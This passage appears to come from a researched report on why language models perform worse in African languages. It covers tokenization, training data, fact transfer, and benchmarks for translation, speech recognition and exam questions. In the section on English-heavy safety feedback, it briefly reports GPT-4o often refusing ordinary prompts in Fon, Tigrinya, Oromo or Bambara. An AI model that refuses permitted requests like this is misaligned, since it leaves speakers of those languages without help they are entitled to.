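Somide treats the ratio of these figures to the English one as the extra cost of the same message. That assumes every language needs the same number of words, but Zulu often uses one word where English uses several. If a Zulu translation of the 20-word message had 12 words, it would take 33 tokens, compared with about 24 in English. It would then cost about 35% more than the English message, rather than the 126% more that Somide's ratio implies. The cost also depends on the tokenizer. Amharic takes 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, but only 2.5 times as many with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer, whose larger vocabulary seems to cover the Ethiopic script much better.

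High fertility may also make answers worse, but this is harder to establish. Lundin and colleagues compared fertility with accuracy for ten models in 16 African languages, using AfriMMLU, a set of translated multiple-choice questions. They fitted a line for each model in each of five subjects. All 50 lines sloped downwards, meaning that accuracy was lower when there were more tokens per word. Only 24 of the slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after a correction for multiple comparisons. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

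They warn that this does not isolate a cause. A language with little text online gets few entries in the vocabulary, so it has high fertility, and models also have less of it to learn from. Either the high fertility or the lack of training text could explain the lower accuracy.

Somide, by contrast, found a correlation of only 0.04 between fertility and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 languages. Wolof has low fertility but very poor scores, while Amharic has extremely high fertility but reasonable scores. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For GPT-4o alone, Lundin and colleagues found a significant slope in just one subject, and it was no longer significant after the correction. Of the 12 slopes that were still significant, ten came from the four models that did worst in African languages. Fertility may matter most for weak models, or it may be a better guide to how little text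 those models learned from.

Somide also concludes that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without worrying about accuracy. That does not follow, because the tokenizer is part of the model, so switching means using a different model that may know less Hausa.

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, separated the effect of tokenization from that of data. They trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers, and in the main comparison they kept the model's design, its sources of text and the number of training tokens the same. They scored the models in bits per byte, a form of loss that allows fair comparison between tokenizers. In all 31 languages tested, models did worse when the language was left out of the sample used to build the tokenizer. *Beyond Text Compression* (2025), which used smaller models, also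 found that tokenizer choice matters more in multilingual tasks than in English ones.

Tokenization therefore has an effect of its own, but giving scarce languages more of the vocabulary did not help them. In one test by Meister and colleagues, the scarcest languages got the largest shares of the tokenizer's sample. Tamil got the largest share, and predictions of Tamil text worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than for any other language. The decline was about half as large when the training text was not repeated. The researchers suspect that the models had too little Tamil text to learn what the extra tokens meant. The study measured how well models predict text, not how accurately they answer questions, and even Tamil has far more text online than Wolof or Twi.

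### Competition for a model's capacity

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and training on different languages adjusts many of the same parameters. Adding languages can therefore make a model worse at the languages it already handled. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

Adding languages to a model can severely reduce its performance on narrow tasks. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested models that rewrite informal spellings in standard form. They did best with two or three languages, and by 12 languages their performance had fallen by about 40%. The fall was 52% when the total amount of training text stayed the same.

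For general language models the cost looks much milder. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and fitted this formula for the loss in a language:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens per language, while $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its corpus were. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity. They estimated $\phi$ at 0.11, so this term grows slowly as languages are added. The third term is the loss due to limited text. They estimated $\psi$ at −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model is also learning others.

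To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or about 32% less text per language. But this calculation gives each language an equal share of the text and leaves out the declining benefit of training on the same text repeatedly, so it is too optimistic for languages that don't have enough text to fill their share.

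Foroutan and colleagues found that training on more languages barely worsened a model's performance in English. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, always including 40 billion tokens of English. English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. However, they included the other languages in proportion to how much text exists in each, so most of the added ones had almost none. When they gave scarce languages extra weight, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, which they attribute partly to the poor quality of the text in the scarcest languages.

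In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also gave scarce languages extra weight, using smaller models. They went from 12 languages to 200 while keeping the amount of text in the original 12 the same. Loss in those 12 rose by an average of 0.080 in ordinary models, but by only 0.014 in models with 32 "experts", a design that stores many sets of parameters and uses only some of them for each token. The extra capacity thus prevented 83% of the increase in loss.

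An average can hide losses in particular languages. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, they needed 1.92 times the computation to restore average performance on the original 50. At that point, the model still performed worse than before in 32 of the 50. Restoring performance in all 50 took 2.32 times the computation.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), which tested models that read text as images, also found that larger models made up the loss. In theory, the loss could be very small, because *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed to represent languages well has to grow only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would therefore take no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. Real models do worse than this, so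 the way developers train them probably wastes some capacity.

A small model on a clinic's laptop is therefore more likely to be limited by capacity than a frontier model is. That would help explain why Gemma 2's gap was about twice as wide as GPT-4.1's. But the two models were also trained on different text, so capacity may explain only part of the difference.

### Facts that do not transfer

A model that has read thousands of English sentences about malaria in pregnancy can still answer a Yoruba question about it incorrectly. Training on those sentences made the right words likely after certain English words. This helps with the Yoruba question only if the model represents that question internally in much the same way as the English one, which it learns to do partly from Yoruba text. With little Yoruba text, the two representations match less closely, and the model may give a fluent guess.

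This is hard to test, because a model that knows a fact in two languages may have read it in both. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, got round the problem by deleting facts from the training text:

1. They took a model with 572 million parameters that had learned from 187 billion tokens, nearly all of them English text or computer code.
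2. They chose 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, and deleted every sentence that mentioned the subjects of those facts from a Persian corpus of about 60 billion tokens.
3. They trained the model further on the remaining Persian text, with some English mixed in so that it would not forget what it knew.
4. They tested it in both languages by having it choose between the right answer and four similar wrong ones.

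Of the facts that the model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. A model trained on the full Persian corpus got 59.7%. The original model, with no Persian training, got 27.5%, roughly what guessing and chance similarities between words can achieve. Knowledge from English therefore added about 12 percentage points, and training on Persian text about the subjects added another 20.

A further check ruled out the smaller amount of text as the explanation. When the team deleted a similar amount of Persian text at random but kept everything about the chosen subjects, accuracy in Persian hardly changed.

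Facts about Persian people and places transferred worst. Of the facts the model knew in English, it got 25.0% right in Persian when they were about Persian subjects and 41.5% when they were about internationally known subjects. The Persian subjects appeared a median of 284 times in the English corpus, compared with 196,000 times for the international ones. If African languages follow the same pattern, general knowledge about malaria will carry over from English better than knowledge about a local remedy or a food eaten in Kano.

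The figures may not apply to Yoruba. Persian has far more text online, which should make transfer easier, but it does not share a script with English, which should make transfer harder. Longpre and colleagues measured how much training on one language helped with another and found that pairs of languages with the same script did better on average. This favours Yoruba, Swahili and most written Hausa, which share a script with English, over Amharic. The model behind the figures was also tiny by current standards, but a larger one may not solve the problem. Oji and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models knew more facts overall but were not much better at transferring them between languages.

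Facts can also fail to transfer into English. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a model correctly located Dharan, a city in Nepal, when asked in Nepali but not when asked in English.

### Feedback and safety examples in English

In its last stage of training, a model learns from sample answers and ratings to follow instructions, admit uncertainty, refuse dangerous requests and tell someone with alarming symptoms to see a doctor. If nearly all the examples are in English, the model has to transfer these behaviours to Hausa, just as it does with facts. It might warn an English speaker about a medicine but omit the warning in Hausa.

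Azime and colleagues say that most research on AI safety has focused on English. They tested whether GPT-4o would reply in the language of the prompt. It usually did in French, Portuguese and Swahili, but it often refused or answered in English when the prompt was in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara.

English-heavy feedback could produce this result, but so could a lack of text in those languages. Some of the failures may not be real, because the team checked the replies with a language identifier, which is unreliable for rare languages. A proper test would give copies of one model the same feedback in different languages and compare how they behave.

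### Why reasoning narrows the gap

Reasoning models write out their working before they give a final answer. Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on AfriMMLU and compared each model's English score with its average across 16 African languages. The gap was 15 points for OpenAI's o1 and 23 points for DeepSeek R1, both reasoning models, and 25 to 40 points for the other nine.

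The most useful comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek V3, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 scored 90.0 in English and 67.1 in the African languages, while V3 scored 88.4 and 54.0. Reasoning seems to have added 13 points in the African languages and less than 2 in English, where there was little room to improve. But the comparison may overstate R1's advantage, because the prompt required every model to reply with a letter and no explanation. R1 reasons before it replies, whereas V3 could not work anything out in writing.

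One likely reason for the improvement is that the model can restate a Yoruba question in English and then draw on what it learned from English text. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that getting models to explore a question through other languages recovered facts they had missed. This worked without further training or outside information, so the facts were already in the models. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that telling a model which language to think in also changes its factual answers.

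Reasoning can also let a model correct a misreading. In the invented example from Kano, a model that first took *ciki* to mean "belly" could switch to "pregnancy" if that made more sense in context. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, which may be why R1's lead over V3 in the African languages was smallest on questions about global facts (7.5 points) and largest in microeconomics (18.6). These explanations are plausible, but comparing finished models does not test them. Reasoning produces many more tokens, which makes answers slower and more expensive, especially on a clinic's own computer.

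### Which causes have experimental support

Experiments support four of the five causes: too little text, poor tokenization, limited capacity and incomplete transfer. The evidence here for the fifth, feedback and safety training, is only a pattern that other causes could explain. The correlations with FineWeb2 size and tokenizer fertility are also weak evidence on their own, since each could partly reflect the other.

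Too little training text is probably the most important cause. Larger models can make up for most of the competition between languages, but extra vocabulary did not help Tamil without more Tamil text, and training on a fact in English was a poor substitute for training on it in Persian. But most of these experiments used small models and few or no African languages, so they don't show how much of the gap in Hausa or Yoruba each cause explains.

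## Tests of translation and speech recognition

Most of the training experiments measured how well models predict text. Someone who relies on a translated leaflet needs to know how often the meaning is wrong, which is harder to measure. Researchers judge translations by comparing them with a human version, using a program to predict how people would rate them, or asking people to rate them.

### How to score a translation

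Overlap metrics compare a system's translation with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the translation that also occur in the reference. The first factor lowers the score when the translation's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$.

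Another metric, chrF++, counts matching sequences of one to six letters and of one or two words. $P$ is the average share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and $R$ is the average share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation:

$$\text{chrF++} = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

Researchers usually multiply BLEU and chrF++ scores by 100. BLEU gives no credit for a word with the right stem and the wrong ending, but chrF++ gives partial credit, so it suits languages with many word forms, such as Zulu.

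Suppose the reference is *Do not take this medicine if you are pregnant*. One system drops the *not*, and another rephrases the warning:

| Translation | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Do take this medicine if you are pregnant | 77 | 88 |
| Avoid this medicine during pregnancy | 0 | 38 |

The dangerous translation gets much better scores than the safe one, which shares no three-word sequence with the reference. In a longer text, the missing word hardly affects the score. A translation of a 650-word leaflet that was perfect except for one missing *not* would still have a BLEU score above 99.

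*It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) found evidence of this problem in the results of a 2018 translation competition. For most languages, the metrics' agreement with human rankings of the systems was worse, or barely better, on sentences with a negation. BLEU did worst on those sentences.

Learned metrics such as COMET are meant to score meaning. A multilingual language model turns the original sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and a smaller network combines these into one score. Developers train the network on translations rated by people until its scores come close to theirs. Learned metrics usually agree with human ratings better than overlap metrics do. However, *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) notes that they sometimes miss wrong names and numbers, which overlap metrics detect. They could, for example, miss a dose of 50 mg mistranslated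 as 500 mg.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, collected more than 63,000 human ratings of news translations into 13 African languages. Bilingual speakers marked everything that a translation had added, left out, mistranslated or not translated, then scored how well it kept the meaning, from 0 to 100. The team used most of the ratings to train a new metric, SSA-COMET, and the rest to test how well various metrics rank translations. These are the average rank correlations with the human scores for ten languages:

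| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.34 |
| BLEU | 0.37 |
| chrF++ | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given five rated examples | 0.63 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.63 |

The standard COMET did worse than either overlap metric, probably because it was trained on ratings in other languages. AfriCOMET, an earlier metric for African languages from *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023), scored between COMET and SSA-COMET, at 0.48 to 0.54 depending on the version. SSA-COMET scored only 0.33 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that was not in its underlying model's training text.

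Even a correlation of 0.63 is too low to rely on when judging a single sentence of medical advice. Human raters also disagree with each other. When two raters scored the same 300 translations, the correlation between their scores was 0.48 for Hausa and 0.11 for Zulu. The Zulu figure may be low because most of the translations were fairly good, which left little difference between them to rank.

### From No Language Left Behind to current systems

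In 2022 Meta's No Language Left Behind project released NLLB-200, a translation model for about 200 languages, 55 of them African. To test it, the project made FLORES-200, about 3,000 general-interest sentences with human translations into each language. Researchers still use both. But the FLORES sentences have been online for years, so newer models may have been trained on them, and reviewers later found mistakes in the translations for four African languages.

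*AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer and harder test, made from plain-language summaries of 230 scientific papers. Professional translators put 7,605 sentences, over 40% of them about health, into Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yoruba and Zulu. The table gives average SSA-COMET scores for single sentences, in both directions. "With help" means that GPT-5.4 and Gemini were given ten sample translations in the prompt, and that NLLB and Gemma were trained further on the project's own sentences.

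| System | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, 2026) | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google, 2026) | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters (2022) | 65.9 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters (2024) | 39.4 | 57.9 |

NLLB nearly matches GPT-5.4 and is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. A clinic without internet access would do better with NLLB, an old model built for translation, than with a newer general-purpose model like Gemma 2. NLLB translates one sentence at a time, and the team did not test it on whole documents. In the whole-document tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tied at 48.3. Google's TranslateGemma, with 12 billion parameters, scored 44.0, the highest of the models a clinic could run itself. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 32.

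NLLB scored 62.8 from English into Hausa when the team trained it on the science sentences, but only 55.7 when they trained it on news. Much of the difficulty is vocabulary. The translators reported that scientific text took them up to ten times as long as general text, and they had to invent terms where a language had none.

No person rated the systems' output. For whole documents, the team used two language models to find the errors, one of which, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also among the systems under test. These two models classed 77–80% of the accuracy errors as wrong translations and 13–17% as omissions. The team says the wrong translations were mostly of specialised terms. That is plausible, but bilingual doctors or nurses would need to confirm it.

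### Why translating into an African language is harder

A system translating out of Zulu can often infer the meaning from the words it recognizes, but to write Zulu it has to get every word and ending right in a language that was rare in its training data. For example, *ngiyakuthanda* means "I love you" and *angikuthandi* means "I don't love you". The first and last letters of the verb mark the negation. Scientific and medical terms add to the problem because speakers may not yet have agreed on words for them.

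For *AFRIDOC-MT* (Alabi, Azime and colleagues, 2025), professional translators put 334 World Health Organization health articles and 271 technology articles into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. On the health articles, GPT-4o's average chrF score was 55.8 when translating from English into these languages and 71.2 when translating from them into English. chrF measures only how closely a translation's letter sequences match those of a reference translation.

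The true gap is probably smaller, because overlap scores in different languages aren't comparable. Written Yoruba marks tone with accents, and a translation with the wrong accents loses points on nearly every word even if a reader could follow it. GPT-4o scored 29.3 into Yoruba and 69.0 into Zulu, but its Yoruba was probably not that much worse. The learned metric in Abdulmumin and colleagues' science test shows a narrower gap. Without sample translations, GPT-5.4 averaged 61.7 into African languages and 68.3 into English. Adding ten samples to the prompt raised the averages to 67.8 and 68.7, which removed most of the difference.

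Alabi and colleagues also asked three speakers of each language to rate some of the health translations from 0 to 100. The table compares GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained further on their own translations.

| Into | GPT-3.5, one sentence at a time | LLaMAX3, one sentence at a time | LLaMAX3, ten sentences at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
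| Swahili | 66.5 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| Hausa | 29.6 | 81.5 | 45.7 |
| Amharic | 14.6 | 64.5 | 27.4 |
| Zulu | 9.2 | 48.1 | 22.5 |
| Yoruba | 7.5 | 65.1 | 44.3 |

GPT-3.5 was passable in Swahili but useless in Yoruba. On longer passages, models also repeated phrases, stopped before the end or switched to the wrong language. Training LLaMAX3 on ten-sentence passages fixed most of these problems and raised its Hausa rating for such passages to 76.7. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The raters did not score GPT-4o or the study's best sentence translator, a version of NLLB that the team had trained further on its own translations.

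### Hausa and Fongbe

The difference between two African languages is wider in a comparison of Hausa with Fongbe (also called Fon), which has 2.3 million speakers, mostly in Benin. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had three speakers of each language rate the same systems' translations of 50 English sentences from 1 (worst) to 5.

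| System | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 |

The paper's summary gives the Hausa range as 4.0 to 4.5, which leaves out Gemini. In Fongbe, two of the three systems got almost the lowest possible score. The test used too few sentences and raters for the decimals to mean much, but the gap between the languages is too large to be due to chance in the sample. Newer models may do better in Fongbe.

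The automatic metrics were a poor guide to these ratings:

- **COMET** gave its highest Fongbe score to a fourth system, the small model Qwen2.5-7B. BLEU and chrF++ both placed that model last, and its output was so bad that the team did not ask people to rate it.
- **BERTScore**, a learned metric that compares words by their numerical representations, gave every system between 0.83 and 0.88. The model behind it represents almost any two Hausa texts as nearly identical (a similarity of 0.995, where 1 is the same), and likewise any two Fongbe texts, so it can hardly tell a good translation from a bad one.
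- **BLEU and chrF++** found the best Fongbe system but not the best Hausa one. Both preferred Claude to GPT-4o Mini, the raters' favourite.

Adjovi and colleagues also report that the overlap metrics matched the human ranking perfectly in Fongbe but only weakly in Hausa. Their own figures don't show a perfect match in Fongbe, where the raters put GPT-4o Mini second and Claude third, but BLEU and chrF++ put Claude second and GPT-4o Mini third. The rank correlation is therefore 0.5, the same as for BLEU in Hausa. The two systems' ratings differed by only 0.02, and a correlation across three systems can't show much.

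Some of the metrics' problems came from the reference translations. The Fongbe sentences came from a web collection of 915,489 sentence pairs, almost as many as the 992,266 in the Hausa collection. In a check of 50 Fongbe pairs, 32% were religious, and the collection also included garbled text and Chinese. A correct translation would lose points when compared with such a reference.

### Pronouns without gender

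Yoruba and Swahili use the same pronoun for men and women. The Yoruba sentence *Ó ní ibà* means "he has a fever" or "she has a fever", but an English translation usually has to use one or the other. If it uses "he", a doctor or program that reads the English will not consider pregnancy.

*Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) measured which English pronouns Google Translate chose in sentences about people's occupations. From Swahili, 76.6% of the translations had a male pronoun and 14.0% a female one. From Yoruba, 48.2% were male, 1.2% female and 38.4% neutral. The remaining translations had no pronoun that the researchers could identify. Google has changed its system considerably since then, so these figures do not show how it performs today.

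Gender bias in translation persisted with language models. *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023) found it in Bengali and five other languages. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023), which covered Turkish, Persian, Finnish and Hungarian, explores one remedy, which is to show feminine, masculine and neutral versions together so that the reader can choose. *Current State-of-the-Art of Bias Detection and Mitigation in Machine Translation* (2024), a review of research on African and European languages, found particularly little work on Swahili.

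### Speech recognition

People who can't read depend on speech recognition, and so do many who can read English or French but never learned to write the language they speak at home. Adjovi and colleagues recruited people through academic networks to judge Fongbe, and nearly all were native speakers. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their own speaking at 4.57, their reading at 3.00 and their writing at 2.00. If educated speakers find it hard to write Fongbe, a health service that requires typing in Fongbe will exclude most other speakers.

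The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with a correct one and counts the wrong words (substitutions, $S$), the missing words (deletions, $D$) and the extra words (insertions, $I$), then divides by the number of words actually spoken ($N$):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The woman in Kano began with seven words, *Ina da ciki kuma ina da zazzaɓi* ("I am pregnant and I have a fever"). If the recogniser writes *Ina da ciwo ina da zazzaɓi sosai*, it has replaced *ciki* with *ciwo* ("pain"), left out *kuma* ("and") and added *sosai* ("very much"), so the word error rate is 3/7, or 43%. The three errors count equally, although only the first removes the statement that she is pregnant. The rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words. If it wrote 20 wrong words in place of these seven, the rate would be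 286%.

*AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognisers on recordings in 20 languages spoken in Africa, including French and Arabic. The table shows word error rates, in per cent, for languages that the systems are said to support. The researchers used OpenAI's own description of language support for Whisper. They relied on earlier studies for chatbots such as GPT-4o and Gemini, or checked that the model could hold a conversation in the language.

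| Language | Whisper large-v3 | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 3 Flash | Meta Omnilingual | Sahara v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62.8 | 74.0 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 11.5 |
| Yoruba | 93.8 | 101.1 | 27.4 | 32.0 | 17.7 |
| Hausa | 95.1 | 118.6 | 31.4 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| Shona | 110.4 | 90.5 | 70.6 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Amharic | 165.8 | 245.4 | 57.5 | 23.6 | 27.5 |

Whisper's word error rate was 3.5% on English audiobooks, but its Hausa and Yoruba transcripts were nearly all wrong. A clinic can therefore learn almost nothing about a system's accuracy in a language from the claim that the system supports it. The newer systems are far more accurate, though still well below the level reached in English. Comparisons between languages are rough, because a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error and words are much longer in some languages than in others.

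The systems also made different kinds of errors. Whisper sometimes inserted invented words where the recording was silent. Chatbots with speech input tended to paraphrase the recording, and sometimes answered a question that nobody in it had asked. An invented sentence in a patient's record could do more harm than an obvious gap.

For the medical part of AfriVox, bilingual speakers translated written English conversations between doctors and patients and read them aloud. The speech is therefore clear and scripted, and it includes any errors or foreign assumptions in the translations (a problem for medical tests generally). On the recordings that seem to make up this part, Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of 29.7% in Hausa and 24.6% in Yoruba, while Sahara had 22.0% and 16.2%. Real consultations, with background noise and people interrupting each other, would probably be harder to transcribe.

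Sahara's lead should also be treated with some caution. Sahara is a product of Intron, which employs Awobade and made the medical recordings. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) describes a second Intron test, which uses unscripted speech. Sahara's average error rate there was 23.8% across 14 languages, compared with about 32% for both Gemini 3 Flash and Meta's system. To find faulty recordings in two of the collections, the team listened to those on which its best model, presumably Sahara, had done unusually badly, and removed about 10% of the total. Most of the removed recordings may have been faulty, but this method excludes some of Sahara's worst results without doing the same for its rivals.

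In the unscripted test, Sahara's error rate varied widely by language. It was 6.6% in Kinyarwanda and 7.1% in Swahili but 35.2% in Fulani, where the other systems' rates ranged from 56% to 73%. Sahara's rate was 20.3% in sentences with numbers and 23.1% in those with names, compared with 16.1% in general speech. It may therefore be especially likely to get doses and the names of medicines wrong, although these rates count errors in every word of the sentence, not just the numbers and names. Its rate for health sentences was also 16.1%, but this is weak evidence about medical speech because Gemini sorted the sentences by topic, and only 42% of its labels were right in a sample that people checked.

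Speech recognisers also make many errors when speakers of African languages use English instead. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) tested recognisers on medical speech in African-accented English, and most had average error rates above 40%.

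## Tests of language models on general tasks

A model that translates Hausa well may still be poor at answering questions in it. Researchers test this ability mostly with exam questions, school mathematics and short reading comprehension exercises, because a program can mark the answers. Most of these tests are translations of English originals.

### Translated exam questions

The best-known exam for language models is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from algebra to professional medicine. Students in the United States collected them from free online sources. Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, had part of MMLU and two other English tests translated. IrokoBench covers 17 African languages, though not every part covers all of them:

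- AfriMMLU has 500 test questions with four options each. There are 100 on each of five subjects: elementary mathematics, high-school geography, high-school microeconomics, international law and global facts.
- AfriMGSM has 250 word problems in school mathematics, and the model has to produce the number itself.
- AfriXNLI has 600 pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

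AfriMMLU covers five subjects, chosen because they seemed culturally neutral and fairly easy to translate. It has nothing on medicine because African schools teach many technical subjects only in English or French, which makes questions on those subjects very hard to translate.

A coordinator for each language recruited professional translators and corrected their work. The translators for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French, so their AfriMMLU questions had been translated twice. Most of the translations scored well on a learned metric. Those in Lingala, Twi and Wolof scored much lower, but the metric's underlying model had not been trained on these languages, so those scores mean little. Some of the language models' low scores in these languages could therefore be due to faulty questions.

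A model that picks options at random gets 25% on AfriMMLU. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$, which gives:

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

The table applies this correction to the results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when the team ran the tests in 2024. All figures are percentages.

| Language | AfriMMLU | AfriMMLU, corrected for guessing | AfriMGSM |
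|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.4 | 83 | 84.0 |
| Swahili | 77.4 | 70 | 78.8 |
| Hausa | 67.2 | 56 | 64.8 |
| Yoruba | 61.2 | 48 | 62.0 |
| Amharic | 59.8 | 46 | 57.6 |
| Twi | 43.2 | 24 | 31.2 |
| Wolof | 37.8 | 17 | 28.0 |
| Ewe | 33.6 | 11 | 8.8 |

GPT-4o's raw score in Wolof was 43% of its English score, but after the correction it was about a fifth. In microeconomics, it got 98% of the questions right in English, 26% in Ewe and 19% in Wolof, which is no better than guessing. Scores for a single subject are rough because 100 questions leave a margin of error of up to 10 points either way, compared with about 4 for all 500 questions.

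The wording of the instructions made a large difference to scores. Adelani and colleagues tried five wordings and reported each model's best result. GPT-4o's best average on AfriMMLU across the African languages was 60.0, but its mean over the five wordings was 54.8.

Translating the questions into English with NLLB before the models answered them raised the average score of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 from 39.9 to 48.8 on AfriMMLU and from 28.5 to 46.1 on AfriMGSM. However, GPT-4o's AfriMMLU average fell from 60.0 to 54.1. Translation therefore helped a model that was weak in African languages, but for a stronger one the translation errors outweighed the benefit.

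*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) keeps all 57 MMLU subjects and covers 42 languages. Professional translators worked on 14 of the translations, volunteers worked on 11, and 16 are machine translations only. The Swahili and Yoruba questions come from a professional translation that OpenAI had already published.

Two hundred people checked 2,850 of the English questions in MMLU and judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, place or dialect. Of the cultures they named, 86.5% were Western. One question, for example, is about which of four statements on voting in the United States is false. A model's MMLU score in Yoruba therefore partly measures how well it can answer questions about the United States in that language.

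### Collections of tasks and the picture in 2025

Exams test only some of what people use language models for. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) combines 21 existing datasets with a new one in which models restore missing accents and tone marks. Its 15 tasks together cover 64 African languages, but its widest translation test covers 57 of them and AfriMMLU only 16.

Running all of this on every new model is expensive, so the team also made AfroBench-Lite, with seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. Azime and colleagues used it for the comparison described earlier, in which the average gap was 14 points for GPT-4.1 and 27 for Gemma 3. The gap varied a good deal by task:

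| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African languages | Gemma 3 (27B), English | Gemma 3 (27B), African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 55.2 |
| Sorting sentences by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 74.2 |
| Inference (AfriXNLI) | 88.5 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 51.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 93.4 | 62.4 |
| Exam questions (AfriMMLU) | 71.4 | 60.2 | 74.2 | 44.4 |
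| Mathematics (AfriMGSM) | 82.4 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 47.5 |
| Translation into the language | 73.1 | 47.3 | 68.9 | 33.1 |

GPT-4.1 identified what users wanted almost as well in the African languages as in English, but its scores for reasoning and writing were more than 20 points lower than in English. Gemma 3 scored 24 points lower in the African languages than in English on identifying what users wanted, and 40 points lower in mathematics.

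Two of GPT-4.1's English scores look too low. It scored 73.9 in reading comprehension, while the much smaller Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) scored 93.7. It also scored 71.4 on exam questions, although Adelani and colleagues had measured 87.4 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 may have given correct answers in a format that the marking program did not recognise. If this happened mainly in English, the true gap was wider than 14 points.

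*Where Are We?*, by Adebara and colleagues, reports scores on their benchmark Sahara, which is unrelated to Intron's speech recogniser of the same name. Only one task, identifying the language of a text, covers all 517 of the benchmark's languages, and the best of 13 models was correct 20.6% of the time. The next widest task, translation, covers 29 languages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 38.9, followed by GPT-4o with 36.9. These scores are hard to interpret because they average percentages of correct answers with overlap scores for translations and summaries, which rarely approach 100, and because there is no English score to compare them with.

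Sahara and IrokoBench also report different scores for the same models on the same tests, so comparing scores across studies can be badly misleading. GPT-4o averaged 52.6 on AfriMGSM in IrokoBench but 17.0 in Sahara. This may be because Adelani and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering in IrokoBench, whereas Adebara and colleagues used short prompts and a random sample of questions in Sahara. Gemma 2 (27B) scored 39.9 on AfriMMLU in IrokoBench and 76.7 in Sahara. The Sahara score is close to the 75.6 it got in English in IrokoBench, so the Sahara sample may have included some English questions.

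### The best models in late 2026

By November 2026 the best models scored almost as well on exam questions translated into Swahili and Yoruba as on the same questions in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, gives Global-MMLU results for four of the company's current models, of which Fable 5.2 is the strongest and Haiku 5.5 the smallest. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score.

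| Model | French | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
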